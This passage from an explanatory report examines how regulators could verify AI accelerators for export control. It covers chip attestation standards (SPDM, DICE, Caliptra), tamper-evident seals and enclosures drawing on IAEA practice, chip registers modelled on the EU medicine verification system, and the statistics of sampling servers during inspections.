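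### SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

If every maker invented its own procedure, an inspector would need separate software for each product. Three open projects aim to prevent this by standardizing different parts of the procedure. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, defines the messages a verifier uses to request certificates and measurements. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, defines how a chip derives its keys. Caliptra is a design for the circuit that holds the first secret and carries out these procedures.

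DICE ties a chip's keys to its firmware. The chip starts with a secret unique to itself and, before running each layer of firmware, computes

*new secret* = *F*(*old secret*, *hash of the next layer*),

where *F* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The next layer receives only the new secret. If someone changes that layer, the hash changes, and so do the secret and all the keys that come from it, which no longer match the old certificates. After a maker repairs a security flaw, the repaired chip has a new key that the flawed firmware never had access to. NVIDIA's attestation key for the H100 follows the same principle.

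SPDM has the widest adoption. NVIDIA's H100 uses it, AMD's MI455X supports it, and the Trusted Computing Group reports that new accelerators are adopting it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends SPDM to parts around the GPU, including several network chips and the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs to each other. An inspector could therefore ask for separate identities from the GPU, the switch and the network card.

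A verifier may not work with every chip that follows a standard. NVIDIA acknowledges that two of its network chips, the ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3, follow a draft of a DICE specification and put their firmware hashes under a label that the official list reserves for another type of data. A verifier written strictly from that list might misread the hashes, so a customs agency would probably have to test its software on each model.

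AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA designed Caliptra, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes as a block that any company can build into a processor, GPU or storage device, with public circuit code and firmware. The four founders decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use the reference code unchanged, so that a review of the public design would apply to every chip containing it. The security company NCC Group assessed an early version for Microsoft in 2023, and its *Public Report* (2023) notes that Caliptra also lets other parts of a chip use its identity through DICE.

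*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) announced a larger version of Caliptra on 14 October 2025. Version 1.0 covered identity and measurement, and version 2.1 adds a complete security subsystem, better key management and cryptography that should resist quantum computers. This resistance matters because a chip's identity has to last as long as the hardware, and a large enough quantum computer could work out an elliptic-curve private key from the public key.

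Adoption has been slower than the list of founders might suggest. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that NVIDIA still offers its own root of trust for each chip family and wants to keep both options. ABI Research knew of no announced product line from the large vendors it discussed, but expected progress to speed up in 2026. A smaller company, Axiado, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in a chip that controls servers. For now, anyone checking an NVIDIA accelerator must rely mainly on a design that only NVIDIA can fully inspect.

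### What a pass shows

A pass means that something holding a maker-certified private key signed an answer shortly after the verifier sent its nonce. It also means that, as far as the verifier knew, the maker had not revoked the certificate, and that the reported measurements satisfied the verifier's policy. An inspector might want to know more than this about an accelerator.

| Question | What a pass contributes |
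|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Strong evidence, if the key has never left the chip |
| Is it the unit recorded earlier? | Strong evidence, if the record contains its certificate or public key |
| Has anyone modified it? | Evidence about the firmware and settings that the chip measures |
| Where is it? | Nothing |
| Who owns or uses it, and for what? | Nothing |

Moving or selling a chip doesn't change its keys, so a diverted chip authenticates just as it did before. A replica can't produce a valid signature by itself, but a signature alone doesn't show which machine contains the chip, so the inspector still has to confirm that it came from the machine in front of her.

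Passing attestation also does not prove that the board and server are original. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a buyer of two second-hand H100 cards was worried because they reported the model code of a different H100 product and had unfamiliar "warranty void if removed" stickers. A reply said that attestation could show, with some certainty, that the chip was a real H100, but that the check would still pass if someone had moved a chip from the other product to this type of card and got it working. It is unclear from the thread what had happened to the buyer's cards.

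An inspector could close part of this gap by collecting identities from several components and comparing the combination with the manufacturer's build record. Assembling a server from substitutes would be much harder if its GPUs, switches and network cards all had to match than if it needed only one genuine GPU. The plain metal, cables and power supplies would still have no electronic identity, and neither would an added device.

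The firmware check shows that the measured firmware matches versions on NVIDIA's list, and NVIDIA's signature shows who approved those versions. Neither shows that the firmware is safe, because if approved firmware contains an undiscovered flaw, every chip running it will still pass. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a software hash is meaningful only when linked to something like an audit. Publishing the software and keeping a permanent log of versions would at least let outsiders look for flaws and make changes harder to hide.

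Researchers have also published attacks on the processor protections that confidential mode relies on, as Gu and colleagues note in general terms. Some of these attacks require physical access. Makers have issued updates for some flaws, but NVIDIA puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its design's scope. That exclusion is reasonable for the product's intended use, which is to keep a customer's data private from a cloud company. Under export controls, however, the person with the chip may be the one trying to deceive the verifier, possibly, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, with a state's resources. If such an attacker has held an accelerator privately for a year, a pass is weaker evidence than it would have been on delivery day.

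### When a chip cannot answer

A failed check does not prove that an accelerator is fake. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a check can fail because NVIDIA has revoked a version of the driver or firmware, in which case the operator needs to install another. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one faulty signal could lead to hardware worth millions being condemned. If an operator checked 100,000 accelerators every day and 1 healthy chip in 10,000 failed, it would have ten false failures a day to explain. Inspectors need a procedure for repeating the check before they accuse anyone.

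An electronic identity check doesn't work on an accelerator in a shipping crate. To run the check, the Malaysian customs officers who stopped 30 servers would have had to unpack them, connect power and cooling, and start suitable software on each. Intel specifies that the driver must run on the same server as the GPU, so a phone or handheld reader can't query a loose chip. For a Hopper GPU in confidential mode, the officers would also need the right processor and a protected virtual machine. Surface marks and sampled records are more practical at a border, with the electronic check reserved for machines that are already running or look suspicious.

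A broken chip cannot respond to an electronic check, even if it is genuine. If an operator with 10,000 accelerators reported that 200 had failed, electronic checks could confirm at most the other 9,800. The 200 might be genuine chips that failed, cheap substitutes or replicas. To distinguish them, an inspector would have to examine the hardware or compare each chip's physical fingerprint with one recorded while the chip still worked.

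Even when every chip responds, the check depends almost entirely on the maker. NVIDIA loads the keys, signs the certificates and firmware, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. Intel's service can return a combined result, but the GPU part comes from NVIDIA, so it is not an independent check of the GPU. If someone stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or a government forced the company to misuse them, false identities could pass with valid signatures. Running the verifier locally avoids sending data to NVIDIA and can let checks continue when its service is down, but the certificates and reference values still come from NVIDIA.

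A draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, describes one way to reduce this dependence. Another party, such as a government at a trusted port, could issue its own identity certificate to a device and request that certificate in later checks, rather than rely on NVIDIA's every time. SPDM 1.3 supports the request for a new certificate, but the draft notes that the device signs this request only with the key awaiting certification. The signature shows that something holds the key, but not that the key is inside a genuine chip. To establish that, the government would need NVIDIA's original certificate or some other proof once, and it would still depend on NVIDIA's circuit to keep the key secret.

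## Seals and enclosures that show tampering

A server can pass an electronic identity check even after someone has opened it, rerouted its cables or added a device that has no electronic identity. Seals and enclosures address this gap by leaving evidence of an opening or reacting to it. They can also protect parts that can't produce a cryptographic signature, such as lids and doors.

Most seals can be cut with wire cutters, so they don't delay an intruder as a lock does, but they can't be closed again without leaving a trace. Each seal also needs a unique identity, unlike a mark of origin such as a hologram, which can be the same on every unit. Otherwise, an intruder could cut the seal off and fit another of the same type.

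An inspector has to confirm that the seal is the one on her list, that it shows no sign of tampering, and that the container has no other way in. The container is easy to neglect, but a seal across a server's lid provides no evidence about entry through the rear panel or the ventilation slots.

### From adhesive labels to electronic seals

The simplest seals are adhesive labels that tear or leave a printed pattern behind when someone peels them off. Electronics makers stick them over screws to detect unauthorised repairs. These labels suit short periods and cool, clean surfaces, because heat and age weaken glue. An ordinary numbered sticker is not a seal, as the stickers in the Super Micro case suggest.

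Loop seals are sturdier. The inspector threads a wire through the container's fastenings and locks both ends into a small metal or plastic body. Nobody can open the container without cutting the wire or forcing the body.

Fibre-optic seals replace the wire with a bundle of light-carrying fibres. In one passive design, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone into one end then forms a pattern at the other end that is unique to that seal, and the inspector photographs it for comparison at the next visit. One type of tag also uses a random pattern as its identity, formed by shiny mineral particles in clear acrylic, much like the glass beads in Pappu's tokens, but its reader is hard to align.

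An electronic seal sends light through the loop while it is in place and records any interruption, so it can show when and how often someone opened the container. A passive seal shows only that someone opened it at some point since the last visit. The electronic seal needs a battery and costs more, but the inspector can reuse it, so it suits containers that people have to open regularly.

### The nuclear inspectors' seals

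The closest precedent for sealing AI hardware is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* describes the basic problem of an inspector who closes a cask of nuclear material, returns three years later, and needs to know whether anyone has opened it.

Since the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard seal has been a wire loop with a copper and brass seal. The inspector snaps a cap onto a base, and both have unique markings on their inside surfaces. When she returns, she examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff complete the check. By the time they find a problem, the inspector may already be in another country.

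In 2022 the IAEA demonstrated a replacement seal that inspectors can check on the spot. It is no larger than a coin, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and needs no tools, battery or maintenance. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. When an inspector attaches the seal, she records its location and takes reference photographs with a dedicated reader. At the next visit she uses the reader to compare the seal with that record, and the reader automatically logs who checked the seal, where and when.

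Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, note that the metal seal design had been used in various forms for more than 50 years. That gave adversaries a long time to study it. Good practice is to replace individual seals periodically and retire old designs, and an AI programme would have to budget for both.

The agency is also changing its electronic seals. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a new model was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, and engineers had finished designing a wireless version. The agency had also installed laser curtains at five facilities to detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask in it. A similar curtain around a row of server racks might make thousands of seals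 unnecessary, though it would also detect every technician who entered.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports more than 24,000 seals, nearly 3,000 field verifications and nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. That is about eight seals per field verification.

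A single large data centre could need as many seals as the IAEA checks worldwide in a year. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72. Sealing each rack once would take about 1,400 seals, a small fraction of the IAEA's annual total. Sealing each two-GPU board would take 50,000, about twice that total.

### How well seals resist experts

Seals have performed poorly in independent evaluations. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory assessed more than 200 kinds of commercial and government seals and reported that it could defeat all of them, most within minutes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also mentions reports that seals used in nuclear non-proliferation have been compromised.

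The Los Alamos testers were specialists who could practise on each design. Defeating one seal on a workbench is easier than defeating hundreds in a busy building, with cameras running and an inspector due at a time the operator may not know. Still, the results show that an intact seal does not prove that nobody has opened a server. A seal raises the chance of detecting tampering, but somebody needs to measure by how much for each design and each inspection procedure.

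### Covers that sense intrusion

An enclosure protects the whole surface of a device rather than a single opening. The IAEA already keeps its surveillance cameras in tamper-indicating containers with batteries that run them for long periods without outside power.

The best-known scale for tamper protection comes from FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that hold secret keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below.

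| Level | Physical protection | Result of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | No special requirement |
| 2 | Opaque cover with seals, a coating or pick-resistant locks | Damage that an inspector can see |
| 3 | Strong case or hard coating; any seals must be individually identifiable | The module wipes its secrets if someone opens a door or removable cover |
| 4 | Envelope that senses intrusion from any direction, with defences against abnormal temperature and voltage | The module wipes its secrets at once |

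Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, and levels 3 and 4 also require a response to it. The usual sensor at the top level is a mesh, a fine conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Drilling or cutting changes the measurement and triggers the response. Another method sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detects changes in how they travel. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of one radio prototype have used only metal probes.

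In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about the devices' defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the devices would withstand an attack by a government laboratory.

FIPS 140-3 protects secrets, which are only part of an accelerator's value. A level 4 rating would be good evidence that a key is hard to steal, but not that a stolen accelerator is useless. If a smuggler opened an enclosure and the chip wiped its keys, the chip could no longer prove its identity or sign reports, but it could still train models unless the designers had made its arithmetic depend on the keys.

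### Envelopes that contain their own key

A mesh that wipes keys needs power at all times, usually from a battery. In 2018 and 2019, Vincent Immler, Johannes Obermaier and colleagues published a design that avoids the battery by making the cover itself a physical unclonable function. The cover is a thin, flexible circuit with a fine grid of electrodes. Tiny manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of capacitances.

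When the device starts, a circuit under the cover first checks for broken or short-circuited electrodes. It then measures the capacitances, derives a key from them and uses the key to decrypt the device's software. A hole in the cover should change the measurements enough to produce a wrong key, leaving the software unreadable.

The 2019 tests used 115 covers made with ordinary flexible-circuit technology. The team measured how much the capacitances varied between covers, which determines how unpredictable the key is. It also tested how the covers held up under environmental stress and physical attacks. The team aimed for protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and the results supported the design. However, the covers enclosed small circuit boards rather than hot accelerators.

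Error correction is harder here than in an ordinary PUF, because it must also fail to recover the key after an intrusion. Suppose a cover yields 128 measurements and the error correction tolerates errors in any ten. It would still recover the key after a hole disturbed only four. The designer needs a method that accepts small changes in many measurements but rejects large changes in a few. This would be especially difficult next to an accelerator, because one part of the cover would be much hotter than the rest.

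Petrie and Aarne identify two further limits. Deriving the key can take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so an envelope may also need active sensors. And if the key is used only to decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs, a single leaked copy of that firmware could make tampered accelerators usable again.

### An enclosure for accelerators

The most detailed proposal for AI hardware comes from a set of 2025 reports that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose placing one or more AI chips in a secure enclosure with all their memory and a "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor the chips and sign statements about their activity, for example that a training run stayed below an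 agreed number of operations. Without the enclosure, the chips' owner could feed the processor false data or read out its signing key.

The enclosure would respond to tampering by wiping all secrets on the AI chip and the guarantee processor, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip. The circuits that detect and respond to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This matters to buyers who fear that a foreign supplier could switch off a whole data centre.

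Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for an enclosure that only has to verify past use, provided that nobody could tamper with large numbers of devices undetected. A promise about future use requires more, because the owner might break it openly. The enclosure then has to disable the accelerator before the owner can get around the rules. The methods they consider include a damaging voltage surge, one-time switches throughout the chip, and a small heat-producing charge on its surface.

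For an early version, Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting seals, locks and cameras to existing data centres. They estimate that this would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and give usable results in one to three years. They also recommend having an outside team try to defeat the design. Building the protections into the accelerators would take longer. They estimate that protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development.

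As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published tests of a working accelerator in such an enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that somebody still needs to design and manufacture. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) called for shielded racks and for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. The standard may create a market for enclosures that keep thieves out, but not necessarily for ones that constrain the owner.

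### Heat

An NVIDIA B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. The enclosure's boundary can run either between the chip and its cooling plate or outside both. If it runs between them, all the heat has to pass through it. The extra temperature difference across a layer is

Δ*T* = *P* × *t* ÷ (*k* × *A*),

where *P* is the heat flow, *t* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Flexible circuits commonly use a plastic film with a *k* of roughly 0.2 watts per metre per degree. For 1,200 watts, a film a tenth of a millimetre thick and two dies with a total area of about 17 square centimetres, Δ*T* is about 350 °C. The chip would fail long before it got that hot. Copper of the same thickness would add only about 0.2 °C, but a mesh needs insulation between its conductors, so a cover in this position would probably have to use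 a heat-conducting ceramic.

Putting the boundary outside the cooling plate avoids this problem but requires openings for air or liquid. For air-cooled servers, Petrie and Aarne suggest blocking the line of sight through each opening with metal-coated foam, whose shape a radio sensor could monitor. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, liquid could circulate in a sealed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. This heat exchanger leaves fewer openings but adds another part that can leak or clog, and it would have to carry the 86 kilowatts that a rack's 72 GPUs would produce at the B200's rated power.

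### Data links and the size of the enclosure

Data also has to cross the enclosure's boundary. A modern network card can carry 800 gigabits per second, and the links between GPUs in a rack are even faster. If the enclosure surrounds one chip, all these links leave it, and an attacker could read or alter the traffic unless the chip encrypts it. Encryption at these speeds needs dedicated circuits. If the enclosure surrounds a whole rack, the fastest links stay inside, and only the network traffic needs encrypting.

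A larger enclosure is also easier to design because it can follow standard rack dimensions instead of fitting a particular chip. But it needs opening more often. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that each accelerator independently has a 5% chance per year of a fault that requires hands-on repair.

| Enclosure around | Advantage | Drawback | Chance of a repair within a year |
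|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU package | Protection can start early in the supply chain | Heat and every data link must cross a very small boundary | 5% |
| A board with two GPUs | An opening exposes few accelerators | Each board design needs its own enclosure | About 10% |
| A rack with 72 GPUs | Standard dimensions, with the fastest links inside | An opening exposes every accelerator | About 98% |

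### Replacing failed parts

An operator could avoid some repairs by including spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. At the same 5% failure rate, a rack that holds 72 accelerators but needs only 64 would have about a 1% chance of running out of spares within a year. Over four years, however, about 13 would fail on average, so most racks would need opening anyway. The eight spares also increase the number of accelerators by 12.5%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the enclosure and 20% if it has high-level support.

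Spares also work better in some networks than in others. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the GPUs connect through central switches, so the rest can keep working around one that fails. Google's AI chips connect in a grid, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

At this failure rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would need about 14 repairs a day. Sending an inspector to each repair would be impractical, but leaving the work to the operator would give it regular opportunities to disguise tampering as maintenance.

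Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem in Sweden, which plans to ship casks of spent fuel to an underground repository about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes applying, checking and removing every seal as an onerous burden for inspectors. It considers seals that operators could handle with the IAEA's approval. The main concern is that nobody can re-verify a cask once it is underground.

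Data centres have an advantage here because they can keep failed accelerators. An agreement could require the operator to film each repair, fit a new seal from a numbered stock, and keep the old seal and the failed part until the next inspection. The inspector could then examine a random selection. This would take some storage space and slow warranty returns, since makers often want failed parts back.

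### Shipping and false alarms

An enclosure may get its roughest treatment on the way to a data centre, when it may spend hours in a freezing cargo hold, fall off a pallet or go through a customs X-ray machine. For the most sophisticated attacks, Petrie and Aarne list sensors that detect radiation, temperature and rapid temperature changes. An ordinary journey could trigger these sensors. Loosening their limits during shipping would reduce false alarms, but shipping is also when a thief or smuggler is most likely to be alone with the hardware.

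False alarms do the most harm when the device responds automatically. If it wipes its keys, someone has to confirm its identity by another method and enrol it again. If the accelerator disables itself, the owner loses it. If one server in 1,000 disabled itself by mistake on its way to a customer, a shipment of 10,000 would lose ten. At $400,000 each, the value of the servers in the Malaysian seizure, the loss would be $4 million.

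An envelope with a PUF may recover from false alarms more easily than a battery-powered circuit, which can't restore a key it has wiped. A cover that is too cold to reproduce its key might be able to do so again after warming up. But a cover bent in a fall might never recover, and the inspector would have to decide whether the damage came from an accident or an attack.

The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its installed digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems, which it attributes to redundant parts and preventive maintenance. It calculates the figure from failures per use, so 99.9% would still mean ten failures in 10,000 uses. An AI inspectorate would need a back-up record, such as a second seal or a camera, to cover the gap each failure leaves.

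### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as "limited" and calls for more research before anyone relies on it for AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, though the public literature suggests this would be very difficult. They also find it hard to estimate the resources an attacker would need for each additional device, which may matter more than whether an attack is possible. A laboratory that needed a week per enclosure would take 19 years to defeat 1,000 of them.

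Inspection and deterrence can work with weaker protection, because a cheat who needs many accelerators has to avoid detection many times. Suppose an attacker can open a server and leave a seal that passes inspection 95% of the time. Opening one server then carries a 5% risk of exposure. If the attacker opens 100 and the inspector checks them all, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

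This is the strongest argument for tamper evidence, but it assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who finds a flaw in the design may escape detection every time, however many servers they tamper with. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several kinds of tamper resistance and evidence. For example, a data centre might use two unrelated seal designs and its existing cameras, so that exploiting one flaw would not be enough to avoid detection.

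Someone also has to act on the evidence of tampering. In 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it was restarting work at a uranium conversion plant and removed the agency's seals. The seals couldn't stop Iran, but their removal left no doubt about what had happened. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that the agency's board held an emergency meeting within days and found Iran in non-compliance that September. After Iran removed more seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, the board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

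After American and Israeli attacks on Iran, the IAEA could not use its seals there to detect tampering until inspectors could examine them. In June 2026 the agency's head said that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any was missing, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the conflict, and Iran had not told it how much survived or where it was.

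## Registers and inspections

The IAEA could estimate how much enriched uranium Iran had before the attacks because its inspectors had kept accounts of the material. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that millions of AI chips existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody was tracking them centrally.

An inspector can do little with a chip's identity, however well proven, unless she has a register to check it against. Suppose an accelerator in a Jakarta data centre answers her challenge and its certificate traces back to NVIDIA. This confirms that the chip is genuine and gives her its identification number. But she can't tell from the hardware whether the chip should be in Jakarta, or whether 60 more should be there with it.

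### What a chip register would hold

Scher and Thiergart propose that data-centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations, and update the record at each sale. They think a government could set this up in under a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a version that requires reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. Ansari thinks a register that tracks each chip from factory to destruction is achievable in the near term and would require engineering work but no fundamental research.

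AI chips already have serial numbers, but *Ohgood*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, says that an identifier used in a register should be hard to remove or forge. A useful register entry would therefore include the chip's public key and preferably a fingerprint of its package, which could identify the chip after it stops working. It would also list the board, tray and chassis that contain the chip, its owner, the company operating it, its site and rack position, any export licence, and any seal numbers.

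Keeping the entry correct for years is harder. The scheme in this table is inferred from those proposals and from European rules for medicines.

| Event | Who reports it | Who confirms it | Change to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chipmaker | Auditor with access to factory records | New entry with the chip's public key |
| Assembly | Server maker | Chipmaker, from its delivery records | Links to a board, tray and chassis |
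| Sale or lease | Seller | Buyer | New owner or operator |
| Move | Operator | Receiving site | New location |
| Repair | Operator | Inspector, who later sees the removed part | Old part unlinked and new part linked |
| Scrapping | Owner | Someone who sees the chip destroyed | Entry closed for good |
| Theft or loss | Owner | Police or inspector | Warning to anyone who reads the chip later |

Requiring both buyer and seller to report a sale catches typing errors and fraud by one side, but not a false story they have agreed on, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare register entries with factory output logs, customs papers and purchase records. These records help most when they come from people with no stake in the sale. The nine people charged in Taiwan in August include a senior manager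 at NVIDIA and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Prosecutors there allege that the group helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports.

Scrapping deserves as much attention as sale, because a working chip can be diverted after being falsely recorded as scrapped. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 accelerators would write off about 5,000 a year. If 2% of those write-offs were false, 100 working accelerators would leave the register each year without anyone forging a mark or breaking a seal. As with repairs, the operator should keep the dead chip until someone has inspected it.

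The first entries in a register are fairly easy to get. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US register before the 2024 election, found that NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so a rule on manufacturers would need the cooperation of only two or three companies. Later transfers are harder to record. The group found no US precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US government could threaten to cut off companies that refused, but allies would probably object to the surveillance.

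Older chips are another gap in a register. Scher and Thiergart would look for them through owners' declarations, and the small number of companies that made the chips would make the search easier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that training spread over many sites needs more hardware in total, which makes it harder to hide from a register covering most chips. But it also warns that newer methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so a developer could add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and exceed a legal limit unnoticed.

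### A register for medicines

The European Union already has a register of medicine packs, with far more entries than a register of AI chips would need. Since February 2019, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) has required a serial number and a tamper-evident device on each pack of prescription medicine in most member states. A square barcode holds the serial number, product code, batch number and expiry date. The serial number must be random enough that a forger has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

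Anyone can photocopy a barcode. The system copes with this by letting each number leave the database only once:

1. The company responsible for the medicine uploads the number of every pack before sale.
2. Wholesalers scan the riskier packs, such as returns and those bought from a trader outside the company's own distribution chain.
3. The pharmacist checks the tamper-evident device, scans the barcode and checks the pack out of the database when handing it over.
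4. A second attempt to check out the same number sets off an alarm, as ABDA's *securPharm* (2026) explains for the German part of the system.

If a forger copies one genuine number onto 1,000 packs, the first pack scanned passes and the rest should fail. The genuine pack may be among the failures, so a failed scan shows that the number has been copied but not which pack is real.

Much of the regulation deals with everyday problems. A pharmacist who checks out a pack by mistake can reverse this within ten days, on the same premises, unless the pack has gone to a patient or the database lists it as stolen, recalled or due for destruction. A company that replaces a pack's label must first check the old number and cancel it, and the database then links the old and new numbers by batch. If the connection to the database fails, the pharmacist notes the number and checks it later. The database logs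 every operation and the user who performed it.

Most of this would suit accelerators. A repair shop replacing a board would need something like the rule for new labels, except that a chip register could link individual units instead of batches. Computing capacity should not be a problem. The medicines system handles about 14 billion transactions a year from more than 145,000 connected users, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation from the organisation that runs the system's central hub. By 2025, companies had uploaded data on 7.1 billion packs in Germany alone, while AI chips number in the millions.

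The medicines database does not show where a pack is, however. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), which reviews how the system was working, notes that it was not designed for tracking, although some manufacturers would like to use it that way. This hardly matters for medicines, because patients soon take them. But an accelerator is used for years after it is sold, and those years are what matter to export officials.

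### False alerts

RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that most of the medicines system's early false alerts came from missing or incorrect uploads. To avoid interrupting the supply of medicines, the system's organisers promoted a "stabilisation period" in which pharmacists could hand over a pack despite an alert if they had inspected it carefully. They extended the period several times, and six member states still allowed the practice in March 2024.

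The organisers wanted alerts on fewer than 0.05% of scans. In early 2024, seven countries had alert rates between 0.16% and 1.17%, mainly because of wrong data, faulty scanners and packs that someone had checked out twice. Some pharmacists admitted that they had stopped checking packs out because alerts held up the queue and annoyed patients. In September 2023, 26% of packs that should have left the database did not, so a forger's copy of one of their numbers could still pass as genuine.

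The figures have improved since then. Queirós gives an alert rate of 0.08% for December 2025, less than half the January 2023 rate, with 90% of packs checked out. In Finland the rate fell to a record low of about 0.01% in 2025, according to Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish system. Finland makes around 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, so this rate still produces about 45 alerts a day.

By comparison, the European Medicines Agency recorded 11 confirmed falsifications between 2019 and the Commission's 2024 report. That count covers only medicines with EU-wide approval, and national authorities handle the rest. Still, the great majority of alerts must be clerical errors. The Commission believes the system has made it harder to get illegal products into pharmacies, but it could not measure the effect. Every national authority that answered its survey thought the legal supply chain had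 been safe before the system was introduced.

A chip register would probably go through something similar. A register of 5 million accelerators that each reported monthly would handle 60 million checks a year. An alert rate of 0.08% would produce 48,000 alerts, and Finland's rate would produce 6,000. An export agency could not send someone to investigate each one. It would need to repeat the check automatically, then look for a typing error, then ask the operator, and send inspectors only for the cases still unresolved. Taking identities directly from the chipmaker's test equipment would prevent many errors.

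Hospitals found scanning every pack too slow, and a group of national experts suggested giving each consignment a single code. Data-centre operators may likewise ask for one code per rack. This would save time, but a rack would still pass inspection if somebody had replaced one of its boards. When a rack is running, though, software can query all 72 of its GPUs almost as easily as one.

### How many servers to check

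A register tells an inspector what should be in a building, but she will rarely have time to test everything. The 2,107 units in the Super Micro audit make a convenient example. The arithmetic is the same as for the mixed lot of chips: if *D* of *N* servers are dummies, and she tests *n* at random with a test that never misses one, the chance that she finds none is

P(finding none) = C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*).

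If 105 of the 2,107 chips (5%) are dummies, an inspector who checks 58 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 21 (1%) are dummies, she needs to check 279 for the same chance.

Real tests miss things. If the share of dummies is *p* and the test catches a fraction *d* of those it meets, then for a sample that is small compared with the stock,

P(finding at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ.

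With 5% dummies and a test that catches half of them, she needs about 119 checks. If she only reads a sticker that the dummies also carry, *d* is zero and she has no chance of finding one, even after 2,107 checks.

| Dummies among 2,107 servers | Share of dummies the test catches | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | All | 58 |
| 105 | Half | About 119 |
| 21 | All | 279 |
| 1 | All | 2,002 |
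| Any number | None | No number is enough |

A clean sample does not rule out a costly loss. An operator with 21 servers missing would pass a 58-server inspection more than half the time, and at the Malaysian price of $400,000 each, those servers would be worth $8.4 million. An agency therefore has to decide how large a loss it wants to detect before it chooses a sample size. Defining that loss as a fixed percentage can mislead at bigger sites. At a site with ten times as many servers, 59 checks would still be enough to detect dummies if they made up 5% of the total, but that would be more than 1,000 servers. Detecting 105 dummies there would take about 590 checks.

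If each check took half an hour, one inspector could manage 58 in 29 hours, or about four working days. She should query every GPU in each server she selects, since an operator could leave only one working GPU in a server that should hold eight.

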